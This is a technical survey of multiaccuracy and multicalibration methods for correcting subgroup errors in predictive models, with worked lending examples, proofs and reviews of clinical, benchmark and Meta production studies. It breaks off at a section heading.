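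Kim and colleagues trained a neural network on CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 photographs, and it reached 98.4% accuracy on test images. They then corrected the network using two other collections. LFW+a resembles the training data, and 79% of its images show men. PPB, which the Gender Shades researchers assembled, is balanced by sex and skin colour but small, with 855 images for the audit and 415 for the test. The auditor received no information about race or skin colour. It applied ridge regression to images compressed by a variational autoencoder. For comparison, the researchers also retrained the network's last two layers on the audit images, which requires access to the model's internals.

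| Error rate | Base model | Multiaccuracy Boost | Retrained layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a, women | 23.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| LFW+a, men | 0.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| LFW+a, black women | 20.4% | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| PPB, everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| PPB, women | 21.6% | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| PPB, men | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| PPB, dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |

Multiaccuracy Boost reduced the error for women by about half on LFW+a and by more than two thirds on PPB. Retraining did better for most groups, though not for black women on LFW+a. With a smaller PPB audit set, Multiaccuracy Boost could outperform retraining.

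#### What happened to the men

On LFW+a, the error for men more than quadrupled. Of every 1,000 images, about 210 show women and 790 show men. The correction reduced the mistakes about women from 49 to 24 and increased those about men from 6 to 25. The overall error rate therefore fell only from 5.4% to about 4.9%. (The paper gives 4.1%, which does not match its own subgroup figures.)

This rise does not contradict the do-no-harm theorem. Three times 0.7% is 2.1%, so 3.2% is within the bound for any β of about 0.003 or more. The theorem also requires the auditor to check the group directly, which was impossible here because being a man is the outcome the model is meant to predict. Nearly all of the base model's mistakes were women classified as men. Shifting scores toward "woman" corrects many of these mistakes but misclassifies some men as women, much as changing the threshold would. The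 published comparison does not test a simple threshold change, so it is hard to tell how much the auditor's search for subgroups contributed.

The balance was much better on PPB, where the percentages correspond to a drop from 35 to 11 mistakes among 88 dark-skinned women and a rise from one to four among about 230 men. With numbers this small, the increase for men is uncertain.

#### What the auditor found

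The auditor's output can also show developers where a model fails. On PPB, the test images with the largest values of |h| in the first round were of women, both black and white, and the images with the smallest were of men in suits. In the second round, after one correction, the images with the largest values were all of dark-skinned women. The auditor found this intersection of two groups without any labels for skin colour.

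The choice of features made some difference. The final error for dark-skinned women on PPB was 13.6% with features from the base model's last layer instead of the autoencoder, and 17.0% with features from the second-to-last layer. Kim and colleagues suggest that a network trained to recognise sex discards information an auditor needs, such as skin colour. The LFW+a results support this less well. The autoencoder gave the lowest error for women on that dataset, but the second-to-last layer gave a lower error for men and, with the corrected total, the lowest error overall.

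### Tests on income and disease

Two further experiments used a decision tree as the auditor and drew the audit set from the same population as the training data. In the first, a neural network predicted income from the Adult census records, without sex or race as inputs. It was trained on 27,145 people, and the audit set had 3,017. In the second, the task was to predict an artificial disease from health data on 40,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large British research database. Kim and colleagues made the disease depend on the health data through a different formula for each combination of sex and age group, and excluded sex and age from the inputs to both the model and the auditor. As a baseline, they trained a separate network for each of the four groups on the audit set.

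| Error rate | Base model | Multiaccuracy Boost | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, everyone | 19.3% | 14.7% | 19.7% |
| Income, white men | 24.9% | 18.3% | 25.3% |
| Income, black women | 4.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Disease, everyone | 18.9% | 16.0% | 19.5% |
| Disease, older women | 36.8% | 26.5% | 37.6% |
| Disease, younger men | 12.8% | 11.6% | 11.3% |

The error fell in every group the paper reports, unlike in the face experiments, where it rose for men. In predicting income, the error fell most for white men, who had the highest error to begin with.

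The separate networks are a weak baseline, since each one learned from only part of a small audit set. Multiaccuracy Boost started from a model trained on eight or nine times as many people. Kim and colleagues also concede that some of the improvement may be due to base models that could have been trained better.

*Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025) corrected risk models for overlapping subgroups defined by features such as age, gender and socioeconomic status, then tested them on patients from different populations. Two experiments simulated changes of place and time and the effects of migration. The gap between average predicted and average actual risk in the subgroups shrank by 71.8% on average. Multiaccuracy targets this gap, so the result shows that the correction carried over to new populations,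 but not that doctors would make fewer wrong decisions.

### Correcting the errors in one step

Multiaccuracy Boost has to search for a violation in every round. Long, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Multiaccuracy*, chose a subgroup class for which a formula gives the worst violation directly. The class depends on a kernel k(x, x′), which measures how similar two people are. In the experiments it is

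k(x, x′) = exp(−b‖x − x′‖²),

which is 1 for people with identical features and approaches 0 as their features move apart. The class contains the functions that weighted sums of such similarities can build or approximate, up to a fixed size (technically, the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space).

For every function c in this class, the violation is the inner product of c with

w(x) = E[(Y − f(X)) · k(x, X)],

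where the average runs over people with features X and outcomes Y. Among functions of a fixed size, the inner product is largest for the one that points in the same direction as w. The worst violation therefore belongs to w itself, rescaled to the permitted size, which Long and colleagues call the witness function. To estimate it for a new person, we add up the errors of the people in the sample, giving more weight to those who resemble the new person. This amounts to a kernel regression of the model's errors.

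The correction adds λ times the witness function to the score and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The witness function predicts y − f, so adding it is the same as subtracting the predicted residual, f − y. Long and colleagues use one sample to estimate the witness function and another to choose λ. They try values between 0 and 1 and keep the smallest that brings the violation below the permitted level.

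The choice of kernel determines which errors the method can find. In the four-cell example, with each sex and each region coded as 1 or −1, a linear kernel, k(x, x′) = x · x′, gives a witness function of zero because the errors cancel for each feature. With the exponential kernel, the witness function is positive in the two cells with a true rate of 0.7 and negative by the same amount in the other two. Adding a suitable multiple of this function to the predictions corrects all four cells.

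One step does not always remove the whole violation. Long and colleagues state that it does for a linear kernel, but their algebra works in general only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. For the exponential kernel, they give no proof and rely on experiments.

The experiments used eight census datasets, covering income, employment, health coverage and residential mobility, and four types of base model. In most cases, the correction reduced the violation on new people to below the target of 0.01, and the AUC stayed about the same or improved. Neural networks needed little correction. MCBoost, a later version of Multiaccuracy Boost, also reduced the violation without lowering the AUC. LSBoost, which aims at calibration, reduced calibration error but made both the violation and the AUC worse.

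Long and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the kernel method, because the comparison measures violations over the class that this method corrects, while the other methods search over linear functions or decision trees. They also leave open how the witness function relates to groups that people would recognise. The function assigns each person a number, so a developer who wants to know whom the model underrates still has to work out what the people with high values have in common.

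### Errors that cancel within a subgroup

A multiaccurate model can give badly wrong scores to everyone in a subgroup. Suppose half of a subgroup scores 0.3 and the other half 0.7, but the true rate is 0.5 in both halves. The average score equals the true rate, so the subgroup passes the audit. A lender with a threshold of 0.5 would accept one half and reject the other, even though both have the same true rate. The mean squared error is 0.29, compared with 0.25 if everyone scored 0.5.

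Multiaccuracy Boost would catch this case if the auditor checked the subgroup, because it separately audits people with initial scores above and below 1/2. But it could miss the errors in a subgroup with scores of 0.1 and 0.3 if the true rate is 0.2 at each score, because both scores are below 1/2. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) shows this problem in simulated audits of confidence scores. Testing the average residual in each subgroup missed errors that depended only on the score, while testing with the score alone missed errors that ran in opposite directions in two subgroups.

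Casacuberta and colleagues calculated how much such cancellation can reduce accuracy. If a yes-or-no rule in the class is right about 90% of people, and a model is exactly multiaccurate for that class, then decisions drawn at random from the model's scores are right at least 80% of the time. For a rule that is right about 75% of people, the guarantee falls to 50%, the same as random guessing.

They also constructed a case in which this happens. A rule in the class is right about at least 75% of people, but among the people with any given score from the multiaccurate model, exactly half have a positive outcome. The scores contain no information about the outcome, so no threshold or other transformation of them can beat guessing. Requiring calibration over the whole population prevents this, because everyone would then need a score of 0.5, and those scores would violate multiaccuracy for a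 rule in the class.

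## Multicalibration and correct scores at every level

Multicalibration requires a model's scores to be calibrated in every subgroup of a chosen class, not just right on average. This rules out errors at different score levels that cancel out in a subgroup's average.

Errors at particular scores matter because institutions usually make decisions by comparing scores with a threshold. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) cites a 2019 study of scores that hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The scores' calibration errors differed by race, so a single threshold could give racial groups different access to care.

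### The definition

Hébert-Johnson and three co-authors proposed the requirement in 2017. Their paper appeared at a conference the next year as Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), *Multicalibration*. Write f(x) for the score, y for the outcome and S for a subgroup in the class C. Exact multicalibration means

E[y | f(x) = v, x ∈ S] = v for every S in C and every score v.

To allow a small error, take the people in S who score v. Let m be their share of the whole population and d their mean residual, the average of f(x) − y. The scores are multicalibrated with error α if

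m × |d| ≤ α for every S in C and every score v.

If the whole population is one of the subgroups, multicalibration implies ordinary calibration. Bayes-optimal scores are multicalibrated for any class of subgroups defined by the model's features.

### Correcting one subgroup and score at a time

The basic algorithm needs the base model's scores and a sample of people with known outcomes. It works as follows:

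1. For each subgroup and score, estimate m and d.
2. If m × |d| is at most α everywhere, stop.
3. Otherwise, choose a subgroup and score that violate the limit, and subtract d from the score of everyone in that set.
4. Return to step 1 with the new scores.

Scores from a real model are rarely identical, so the algorithm sorts them into bins, of width 0.1 for example, and treats each bin as one score level. It shifts all scores in a set by the same amount and ignores sets with very few people.

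Suppose the lender from the earlier examples runs this algorithm with α = 0.01. The class contains everyone, group A, group B and the recent immigrants. The immigrants' scores are 0.4 too low, which gives the violation of 0.02 calculated earlier, so the first round raises their scores to 0.6.

| | People | Would repay | Original score | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high scorers | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
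| Group A, low scorers | 500 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Group B, high scorers | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Group B, recent immigrants | 100 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Group B, other low scorers | 700 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

This correction exposes a second error. Of the 700 people in group B who still score 0.2, only 100 (14%) would repay. Their scores were too high from the start, but the immigrants' low scores had balanced them out. The violation is now 0.35 × 0.057 = 0.02, so the second round lowers these scores to 0.14. No violations remain, so the algorithm stops.

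#### Why the algorithm stops

Subtracting d from the scores in a set changes the mean squared error there to

E[(f − d − y)²] = E[(f − y)²] − 2d · E[f − y] + d² = E[(f − y)²] − d²,

because E[f − y] is d. Over the whole population, the squared error therefore falls by m × d². The algorithm corrects a set only when m × |d| is more than α, and m is at most 1, so

m × d² = (m × |d|)² / m ≥ α².

The squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below 0, so there are at most 1/α² rounds. If a shift takes a score outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it back to the nearest end brings it closer to both possible outcomes and lowers the error further.

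The lender's scores start with a squared error of 0.16, so the bound is 0.16 / 0.01² = 1,600 rounds. The actual run took two rounds. The first lowered the error by 0.008 and the second by 0.001.

The same argument shows that multicalibration does not trade accuracy for fairness in the way parity constraints do. Every round makes the scores more accurate, provided the sample is large enough to estimate d well. The final model is the base model plus a list of corrections. To score a new person, the lender goes through the corrections in order and applies each one only if the person belongs to its subgroup and currently has the relevant score.

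### Finding a violation is a learning problem

The first step of each round is slow when the class is large. The roughly 438,000 subgroups described earlier, each split into ten score bins, give more than four million sets to check. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, the first version of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' paper, shows that a faster search is possible exactly when weak agnostic learning is possible for the class.

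A weak agnostic learner receives examples with yes-or-no labels. If some rule in the class does noticeably better than guessing, the learner must return a rule that also beats guessing, though perhaps by much less. "Weak" refers to this modest goal. "Agnostic" means the labels can follow any pattern, so the class need not contain a rule that predicts them well.

Such a learner finds violations by training on the people at one score, with their residuals as labels. If a subgroup's residuals do not average to zero, membership in that subgroup helps predict the residuals, so the learner must return a function that also helps predict them. Shifting the scores in line with that function's predictions lowers the squared error.

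Conversely, a fast method for finding violations would also be a fast weak agnostic learner. To predict labels with it, we give everyone a score of 0.5, so every residual is 0.5 or −0.5 depending on the label. Any subgroup whose residuals do not average zero then gives us a rule that beats guessing.

This is a problem in theory because no known weak agnostic learner is fast on all data, even for some very simple classes, such as subgroups defined by any combination of required features. In practice, developers use ordinary learning algorithms such as decision trees, which often find violations but are not guaranteed to.

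### Multicalibration as a game

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, describe the task as a repeated game between two algorithms. In each round, the learner proposes scores and the adversary chooses a subgroup, a score level and a direction (too high or too low). The learner's loss is the average error in that direction for that subgroup and level. Proposing the true probabilities would keep this loss at zero whatever the adversary chose, so if both algorithms play well for long enough, the learner ends up with only small violations of multicalibration.

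Playing well can mean making a best response, the best choice against the other side's latest move. It can also mean using a no-regret method, whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight.

Haghtalab and colleagues' learner uses a no-regret method that needs no data of its own. If the adversary picks "too high" for a subgroup and score level, the learner multiplies the predicted odds for everyone in that set by a fixed factor below 1. Multiaccuracy Boost changes scores in much the same way, whereas the basic algorithm must estimate the mean residual to set the size of the shift.

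Different pairings give different multicalibration algorithms:

- If the adversary makes a best response, it searches the class for the largest violation in every round. This closely resembles the original algorithm and produces one fixed set of scores. When there are k possible outcomes, the number of searches grows with log k, compared with k for an earlier method.
- If the adversary also uses a no-regret method, it keeps a weight on every possible choice and updates the weights using one new example per round. This takes less data, but the result is a random choice among the scores from all the rounds.
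- If the learner makes a best response to a no-regret adversary, the scores stay multicalibrated on average over a stream of cases, even if the population changes unpredictably along the way.

Random scores can satisfy the definition in an unhelpful way. Suppose half the population always has a negative outcome and the other half always has a positive one. One model scores the negatives 0 and the positives 0.5, and another scores them 0.5 and 1. If a coin toss decides which model to use, half of all the people who score 0.5 have a positive outcome, so the combination is calibrated over the whole population. But neither model is calibrated, since the first gives 0.5 only to positives and the second gives it only to negatives.

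Haghtalab and colleagues also address the weak protection of small subgroups, a problem that multicalibration shares with multiaccuracy. If a subgroup is 1% of the population, all its members have the same score, and α is 0.01, then d can be as large as 1. One of their algorithms scales the permitted error with the square root of the subgroup's size, which limits d to 0.1. Another limits d to 0.01, but the developer must be able to collect extra data from each small subgroup.

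### Calibrated multiaccuracy

Between multiaccuracy and multicalibration lies calibrated multiaccuracy. It requires scores to be right on average in every subgroup and calibrated over the whole population, but not calibrated within each subgroup. Suppose two groups are the same size, and half of each group scores 0.4 and the other half 0.6:

| | True rate at score 0.4 | True rate at score 0.6 | Average |
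|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Both groups | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The average score is right in each group, and the scores are calibrated over both groups together. However, they don't help predict who in group 1 will have a positive outcome, and they understate the differences in group 2. Multicalibration would require scores of 0.5 for everyone in group 1, and scores of 0.3 and 0.7 in group 2.

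#### What calibration over the whole population adds

Multiaccurate scores can be useless for decisions unless they are also calibrated over the whole population. Casacuberta and colleagues proved that when scores have both properties, accepting everyone who scores above 0.5 is right at least as often as the best yes-or-no rule in the class.

The proof has two short steps. Calibration implies that at score v, this decision is right for a share v of people if v is above 0.5, and for a share 1 − v otherwise. Both equal 0.5 + |v − 0.5|, so over the whole population

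share right using the score = 0.5 + average of |f(x) − 0.5|.

Now take any rule in the class. Multiaccuracy makes the scores right on average both among the people the rule accepts and among those it rejects. The rule's true accuracy is therefore the same as it would be if the scores were the true probabilities. In that case no rule could be right about a person with probability above 0.5 + |f(x) − 0.5|, so

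share right using the rule ≤ 0.5 + average of |f(x) − 0.5|.

If each condition holds only up to an error τ, the score's accuracy is at most 2τ below the best rule's.

Calibrated multiaccuracy also takes much less computation to reach than multicalibration. Casacuberta and colleagues compare how many times each algorithm must call a weak agnostic learner that returns rules with correlation β, where correlation is the share of people a rule gets right minus the share it gets wrong. The number of calls grows as 1/β² for multiaccuracy and calibrated multiaccuracy, and as 1/(τ²β⁴) for multicalibration with error τ. With β = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, and leaving out constant factors, that is 400 calls for either of the first two and 16 million for multicalibration.

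These are worst-case figures for a stricter definition of multicalibration than the one the basic algorithm uses. This stricter definition adds up the violations at all score levels, so the algorithm must also correct errors at scores that few people receive.

Casacuberta and colleagues note that developers can achieve calibrated multiaccuracy with standard regression and calibration software. Correcting the subgroup averages can disturb calibration, and recalibrating can disturb the averages, so a developer may have to alternate between the two steps. Both steps lower the squared error, so the process ends for the same reason the basic algorithm does.

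### One score for many decisions

Institutions that use the same score may face different costs. A lender that earns 1 on a good loan and loses 1 on a bad one should accept applicants whose chance of repaying is above 0.5. If it loses 4 on a bad loan, the cut-off should be 0.8. A loss function records how bad each action is under each outcome, and developers normally train a separate model for each loss function.

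An omnipredictor is a single score that can be used with any loss function in a family. Each user takes the action that would be best for their own loss if the score were the true probability. They then do about as well as they would with the rule in a comparison class that is best for that loss. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) explains that users need only a person's score to choose this action, so nobody has to train a new model for each loss.

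*Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced the idea and showed that multicalibrated scores have this property for every loss function that is convex and cannot change too steeply. When the comparison class contains only yes-or-no rules, calibrated multiaccuracy is enough. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) gives an argument that compares the real outcomes with simulated ones, drawn at random using the scores as probabilities:

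1. Because the scores are calibrated, a user who acts on them has the same expected loss on real outcomes as on simulated ones.
2. Because the scores are multiaccurate, each rule in the class also has the same expected loss on both.
3. On the simulated outcomes, the scores are the true probabilities, so no rule can beat a user who acts on them.

It follows that no rule in the class can beat that user on the real outcomes either.

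Pool Adjacent Violators, a standard calibration method, gives a narrower guarantee. It replaces each score with the share of positive outcomes at that score and merges neighbouring scores whenever a higher one would end up with a lower share. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that the result is an omnipredictor relative to every other adjustment of the scores that never reverses their order. Since the method distinguishes people only by their scores, it cannot correct errors that differ between people with the same score.

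#### Serving every user without being fair to subgroups

Almost every known method for building omnipredictors uses some form of multicalibration or calibrated multiaccuracy. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that this is not necessary. An omnipredictor's predictions need not even be correct on average over the whole population.

A simple case of their construction divides the population by sex and region into four equal cells. Northern women and southern men always have a positive outcome, and everyone else always has a negative one. The comparison rules use only sex or only region, so none of them beats guessing. A score of 0.5 for everyone is multicalibrated for these rules and is therefore an omnipredictor. Raising the score to 1 for everyone with a positive outcome moves scores only towards the truth, which cannot increase any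 user's loss, so the new score is still an omnipredictor. However, its average is 0.75, and only half the population has a positive outcome.

The new score helps its users, who now identify all the positives. But the people with negative outcomes still score 0.5 even though their true probability is zero, and the definition of an omnipredictor does not require correcting that error.

The answer changes for a stronger property, loss outcome indistinguishability. It requires that the difference in loss between acting on the score and following a rule be about the same on real and simulated outcomes. A lender could then estimate from the scores alone how much it gains by using them instead of the rule. Under mild conditions, this property is equivalent to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy. Scores can therefore give every user low losses without being fair to subgroups, but they must meet a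 subgroup requirement if they are also to predict those losses correctly.

### Correct scores still leave gaps between groups

Multicalibration does not imply equal acceptance rates or equal error rates. After the two corrections in the lending example, a threshold of 0.5 gives these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 69% |
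| False positive rate | 20% | 12% |

A richer class would not necessarily help, because even the true probabilities can leave such gaps. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* gives the example of Tay–Sachs disease, an inherited disorder much more common in some populations than in others. Accurate risk scores will flag more people in the populations where it is more common, and forcing the rates to be equal would mean missing cases or raising false alarms.

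### Thresholds for overlapping groups

To close the remaining gaps, an institution can apply a parity constraint to the multicalibrated score. Hardt and colleagues' thresholds require each person to belong to only one group. Ten overlapping groups, such as women, people under 30 and members of an ethnic minority, can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a separate threshold for each would often be based on very few people. Globus-Harris and colleagues proved that ten numbers are enough to set the thresholds for all the combinations.

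Take the goal of equalising false positive rates. Each group g gets a price λ_g, which is positive if the group's false positive rate would otherwise be too high and negative if it would be too low. Let g(x) be 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and let β_g be the group's share of all the people with negative outcomes. For each person, the prices add up to a surcharge

s(x) = Σ_g λ_g (g(x) − β_g).

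Rejecting someone is a mistake with probability f(x). Accepting them is a mistake with probability 1 − f(x), and the surcharge raises the cost of that mistake from 1 to 1 + s(x). Accepting is cheaper when (1 − f(x))(1 + s(x)) < f(x), which rearranges to

f(x) > (1 + s(x)) / (2 + s(x)),

as long as 2 + s(x) is positive. With no surcharge, the threshold is 0.5.

Suppose the groups are women and people under 30, each with half of the negative outcomes, and the Lagrange multipliers are −0.4 for women and 0.6 for people under 30. These two multipliers set all four thresholds, which are 0.33 for older women, 0.47 for older men, 0.52 for younger women and 0.60 for younger men.

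To find the penalties, the algorithm first sets them all to zero and applies the resulting thresholds. It then raises the penalty for groups whose false positive rate is too high, lowers it for groups whose rate is too low, and repeats. It doesn't need recorded outcomes, because 1 − f(x) estimates each person's chance of a negative outcome. The final rule picks at random among the thresholds from all the rounds.

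Multicalibrating first can reduce the accuracy lost to the constraint. With the lender's corrected scores, the best way to equalise the false positive rates is to accept, at random, about 9% of the low scorers in group B who are not immigrants. The rates are then 20% in both groups, and 78.7% of decisions are correct. With the original scores, the lender would have to accept 15% of all the low scorers in group B, and 76.4% of decisions would be correct.

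#### The guarantee and a test

Globus-Harris and colleagues compare their rule with the best fair rule in a chosen class of models. If the score is multicalibrated with total error α, the rule's error rate exceeds that of the best fair rule by at most

5α + 4√α.

The score must be multicalibrated for the groups, for the set of people each model in the class accepts, and for the intersections of those sets with the groups. When the groups overlap one another, the score must also be correct on the sets that the new thresholds create. Otherwise the algorithm could misestimate its own errors, because it uses the score to estimate them.

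The bound is loose. Keeping the extra error to about four percentage points requires α = 0.0001, and with ten groups the theorem then requires roughly 250 billion rounds of updates to the Lagrange multipliers. Globus-Harris and colleagues used only 2,000 rounds when they tested the method on census data from Pennsylvania, with overlapping groups defined by gender and race. Their base model was a standard set of boosted decision trees, which they did not multicalibrate. The corrected rule had an error rate of 19.9%, and its largest violation was 0.0098, just under the permitted 0.01.

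That limit applies to the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the share of the population that is in the group and has a negative outcome. A limit of 0.01 allows a gap of five percentage points when that share is 20%, and 50 points when it is 2%, so a rule can pass this test and still treat a small minority very differently from everyone else.

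## Tests of subgroup calibration on benchmarks and in production

In theory, multicalibration makes predictions more accurate. Ordinary training does too, and labelled examples set aside for a correction can't be used to train the model. A separate correction is therefore worthwhile only if the base model still makes errors in subgroups and there is enough data to find them.

### Correcting clinical risk formulas

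Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, corrected two published formulas that doctors use. The Pooled Cohort Equations estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease, and FRAX estimates the risk of a fracture from osteoporosis. The study covered 1,021,041 patients for the cardiovascular formula and 1,116,324 for FRAX. It defined subgroups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

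The cardiovascular formula and FRAX were both well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many subgroups. Barda and colleagues measured this with calibration-in-the-large, which compares a subgroup's average predicted risk with the share of its members who had the disease or fracture. An adapted version of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm reduced the variance of this measure across subgroups by 98.8% for the cardiovascular formula and 94.3% for FRAX. In later tests by Kapash and colleagues on patients from different populations, the variance fell by 70.7%.

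The test conditions favoured the correction. According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, each subgroup had at least 5,000 people. If 5% of a group that size fall ill, chance typically moves the observed rate by only about 0.3 percentage points, so errors are easy to detect. The test patients were separate from those used to fit the correction, but none came from another institution. The formulas had also been fitted to other patients, so there was plenty to correct. A model trained on these million records might have needed much less correction.

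### Comparing corrections with ordinary training

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), by Hansen, Devic and colleagues, tests when a correction improves on ordinary training. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two image and two language datasets. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping subgroups, such as black women or online comments that mention Muslims, and each subgroup made up at least 0.5% of the data. The algorithms were Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original one and Haghtalab and colleagues' game-based family.

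The comparison also included standard calibration methods, which ignore subgroups. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the scores:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·s + b))),

where s is the old score and the numbers a and b minimise the cross-entropy on held-back examples. Isotonic regression instead uses Pool Adjacent Violators to fit the best curve that never falls as the old score rises. Neither method can treat people with the same old score differently, so both would miss the lender's underrated immigrants.

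To measure calibration error, Hansen and colleagues sorted scores into ten bins and calculated the gap between the average score and the share of positive outcomes in each bin. They then averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of people in its bin. They also used a smoothed version that does not depend on where the bins begin and end. For each model, they reported the largest error in any subgroup.

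The table shows the smoothed version of this worst-group error for some of the tests. MEPS is an American survey of about 11,000 households, and the task was to predict whether a household makes at least ten medical visits. DistilBERT and ResNet-56 are neural networks.

| Data and base model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original algorithm | Game-based algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
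| MEPS, small neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| MEPS, random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| MEPS, logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| MEPS, decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| MEPS, support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| MEPS, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Toxic comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
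| Amazon reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.081 |

On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated in the subgroups too. Multicalibration algorithms improved neural networks, random forests and logistic regression by at most about 0.01 on most datasets, the exception being a set of mortgage applications, where they improved them by 0.03 to 0.07. Support vector machines, decision trees and naive Bayes usually improved by 0.05 or more, but isotonic regression often did nearly as well as the multicalibration algorithms.

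On MEPS, the original algorithm has the same calibration error (0.104) and accuracy (83.5%) with all six base models, probably because the best setting used all the training data for the correction and left none to train a base model. About 83% of households make fewer than ten visits, so predicting this for every household would be almost as accurate. The low calibration error doesn't show that the scores can distinguish these households from those that make ten or more visits.

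Corrections helped more on images and text. The original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six tests, sometimes by half or more. For one network that detects tumours in tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six and had the lowest error on the toxic comments.

#### Settings and held-back data

The best settings for the algorithms, such as the permitted error, varied widely. Across 30 combinations of tabular dataset and base model, the game-based algorithms needed at least 15 different configurations for their best results. Many settings gave no improvement over the base model. Searching for good settings took one to two hours for a single tabular model with 100,000 examples, and longer for images and text. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying isotonic regression first, since it is fast and has no settings, and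 then checking whether the worst-group error is acceptable.

Holding back data for the correction can also make the model less accurate. On the mortgage data, the neural network had its lowest worst-group calibration error when 40% of the training data went to the correction, but it was most accurate when 10% did. Its accuracy was about two percentage points lower at 40% than at 10%.

Using the same data for training and correction avoids this choice but often works badly. A neural network can fit its training data so closely that few errors remain there to correct, even though it makes errors on new people. On credit card data, reusing the training examples raised the worst-group error of many corrected models by 0.05 to 0.1.

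### Why ordinary training can be enough

A loss is proper if reporting the true probability minimises its expected value. Squared error and cross-entropy are proper. Minimising such a loss removes any subgroup error that the model is flexible enough to correct.

As before, let m be the population share of the people in one subgroup who have one particular score, and d their mean residual. Subtracting d from their scores lowers the squared error by m × d². Suppose that training could have produced the model with this change, and that its actual result is within ε of the lowest squared error it could have reached. Then m × d² can be at most ε, so

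|d| ≤ √(ε / m).

With ε = 0.0001, the mean residual is at most 0.045 in a group that makes up 5% of the population and at most 0.14 in one that makes up 0.5%, so ordinary training gives a weaker guarantee for smaller groups.

Hansen and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Błasiok and co-authors that applies this idea to neural networks. Minimising the loss over a family of large networks gives multicalibration for the subgroups that smaller networks can identify. The proof assumes that training finds the best network, which may not happen in practice.

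The theory helps explain which models needed correction. Support vector machines minimise a loss that is not proper. Naive Bayes treats features as independent, so it counts overlapping evidence more than once and its scores become too extreme. Decision trees can overfit their training data. For image and text models, Hansen and colleagues suggest that the networks had not learned to recognise the relevant subgroups well enough.

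### MCGrad

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, reached a more favourable conclusion about separate corrections. Their algorithm, MCGrad, runs on hundreds of models at Meta. Seven of the eight authors are affiliated with the company, so the people who built and deployed the system also evaluated it.

#### How the algorithm works

MCGrad does not need a list of subgroups, only the features that could define them. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors that the previous ones left. It works as follows:

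1. Give the trees each person's features and current score, and train them to predict the outcome by adding corrections to the score's log-odds.
2. Multiply all the new log-odds by one number, chosen to minimise the cross-entropy.
3. Check the new scores on a validation set. If their cross-entropy is lower than before, return to step 1 with the new scores. Otherwise, discard this round.
4. Repeat the successful rounds on all the data, including the validation set.

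Including the score as a feature allows a tree to pick out, for example, people under 30 who score between 0.7 and 0.8. Multicalibration concerns sets like these, and boosting brings their average residuals close to zero. However, the trees group people by their old scores, and people who share a new score may still have errors in common, so more rounds are needed until the scores settle. The multicalibration error more than doubled on six of 11 public datasets when training stopped after one round. Several of the larger datasets needed 20 to 35 rounds.

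The rescaling in step 2 saves time. Boosting takes small steps by design, so its corrections tend to be slightly too weak. Multiplying the log-odds by a number just above 1 fixes this without adding more trees.

Two safeguards limit overfitting in MCGrad. If the first round fails the check in step 3, MCGrad returns the base model unchanged. It also corrects a set of people separately only if the sum of f × (1 − f) over the set, where f is a person's score, is at least 20. That takes 80 people with scores of 0.5 but about 2,000 with scores of 0.01. Without this minimum, a few dozen low scorers who all happened to have negative outcomes could push the scores in their set almost to zero.

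#### Measuring the strength of the evidence

Tax and colleagues use a metric called multicalibration error. They sort the people in each subgroup by score and find the range of scores whose residuals have the largest sum in absolute value. They divide that absolute value by the number of people in the subgroup, then by the standard deviation expected from chance if the scores were right. The multicalibration error is the largest result across all subgroups.

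This metric measures how strong the evidence of an error is, not how large the error is. If everyone in a subgroup scores 0.5 and 52% have positive outcomes, the metric is 4 for a subgroup of 10,000 people and 40 for one of a million. It averages about 1.6 for a single subgroup with perfectly calibrated scores.

#### Results on public data

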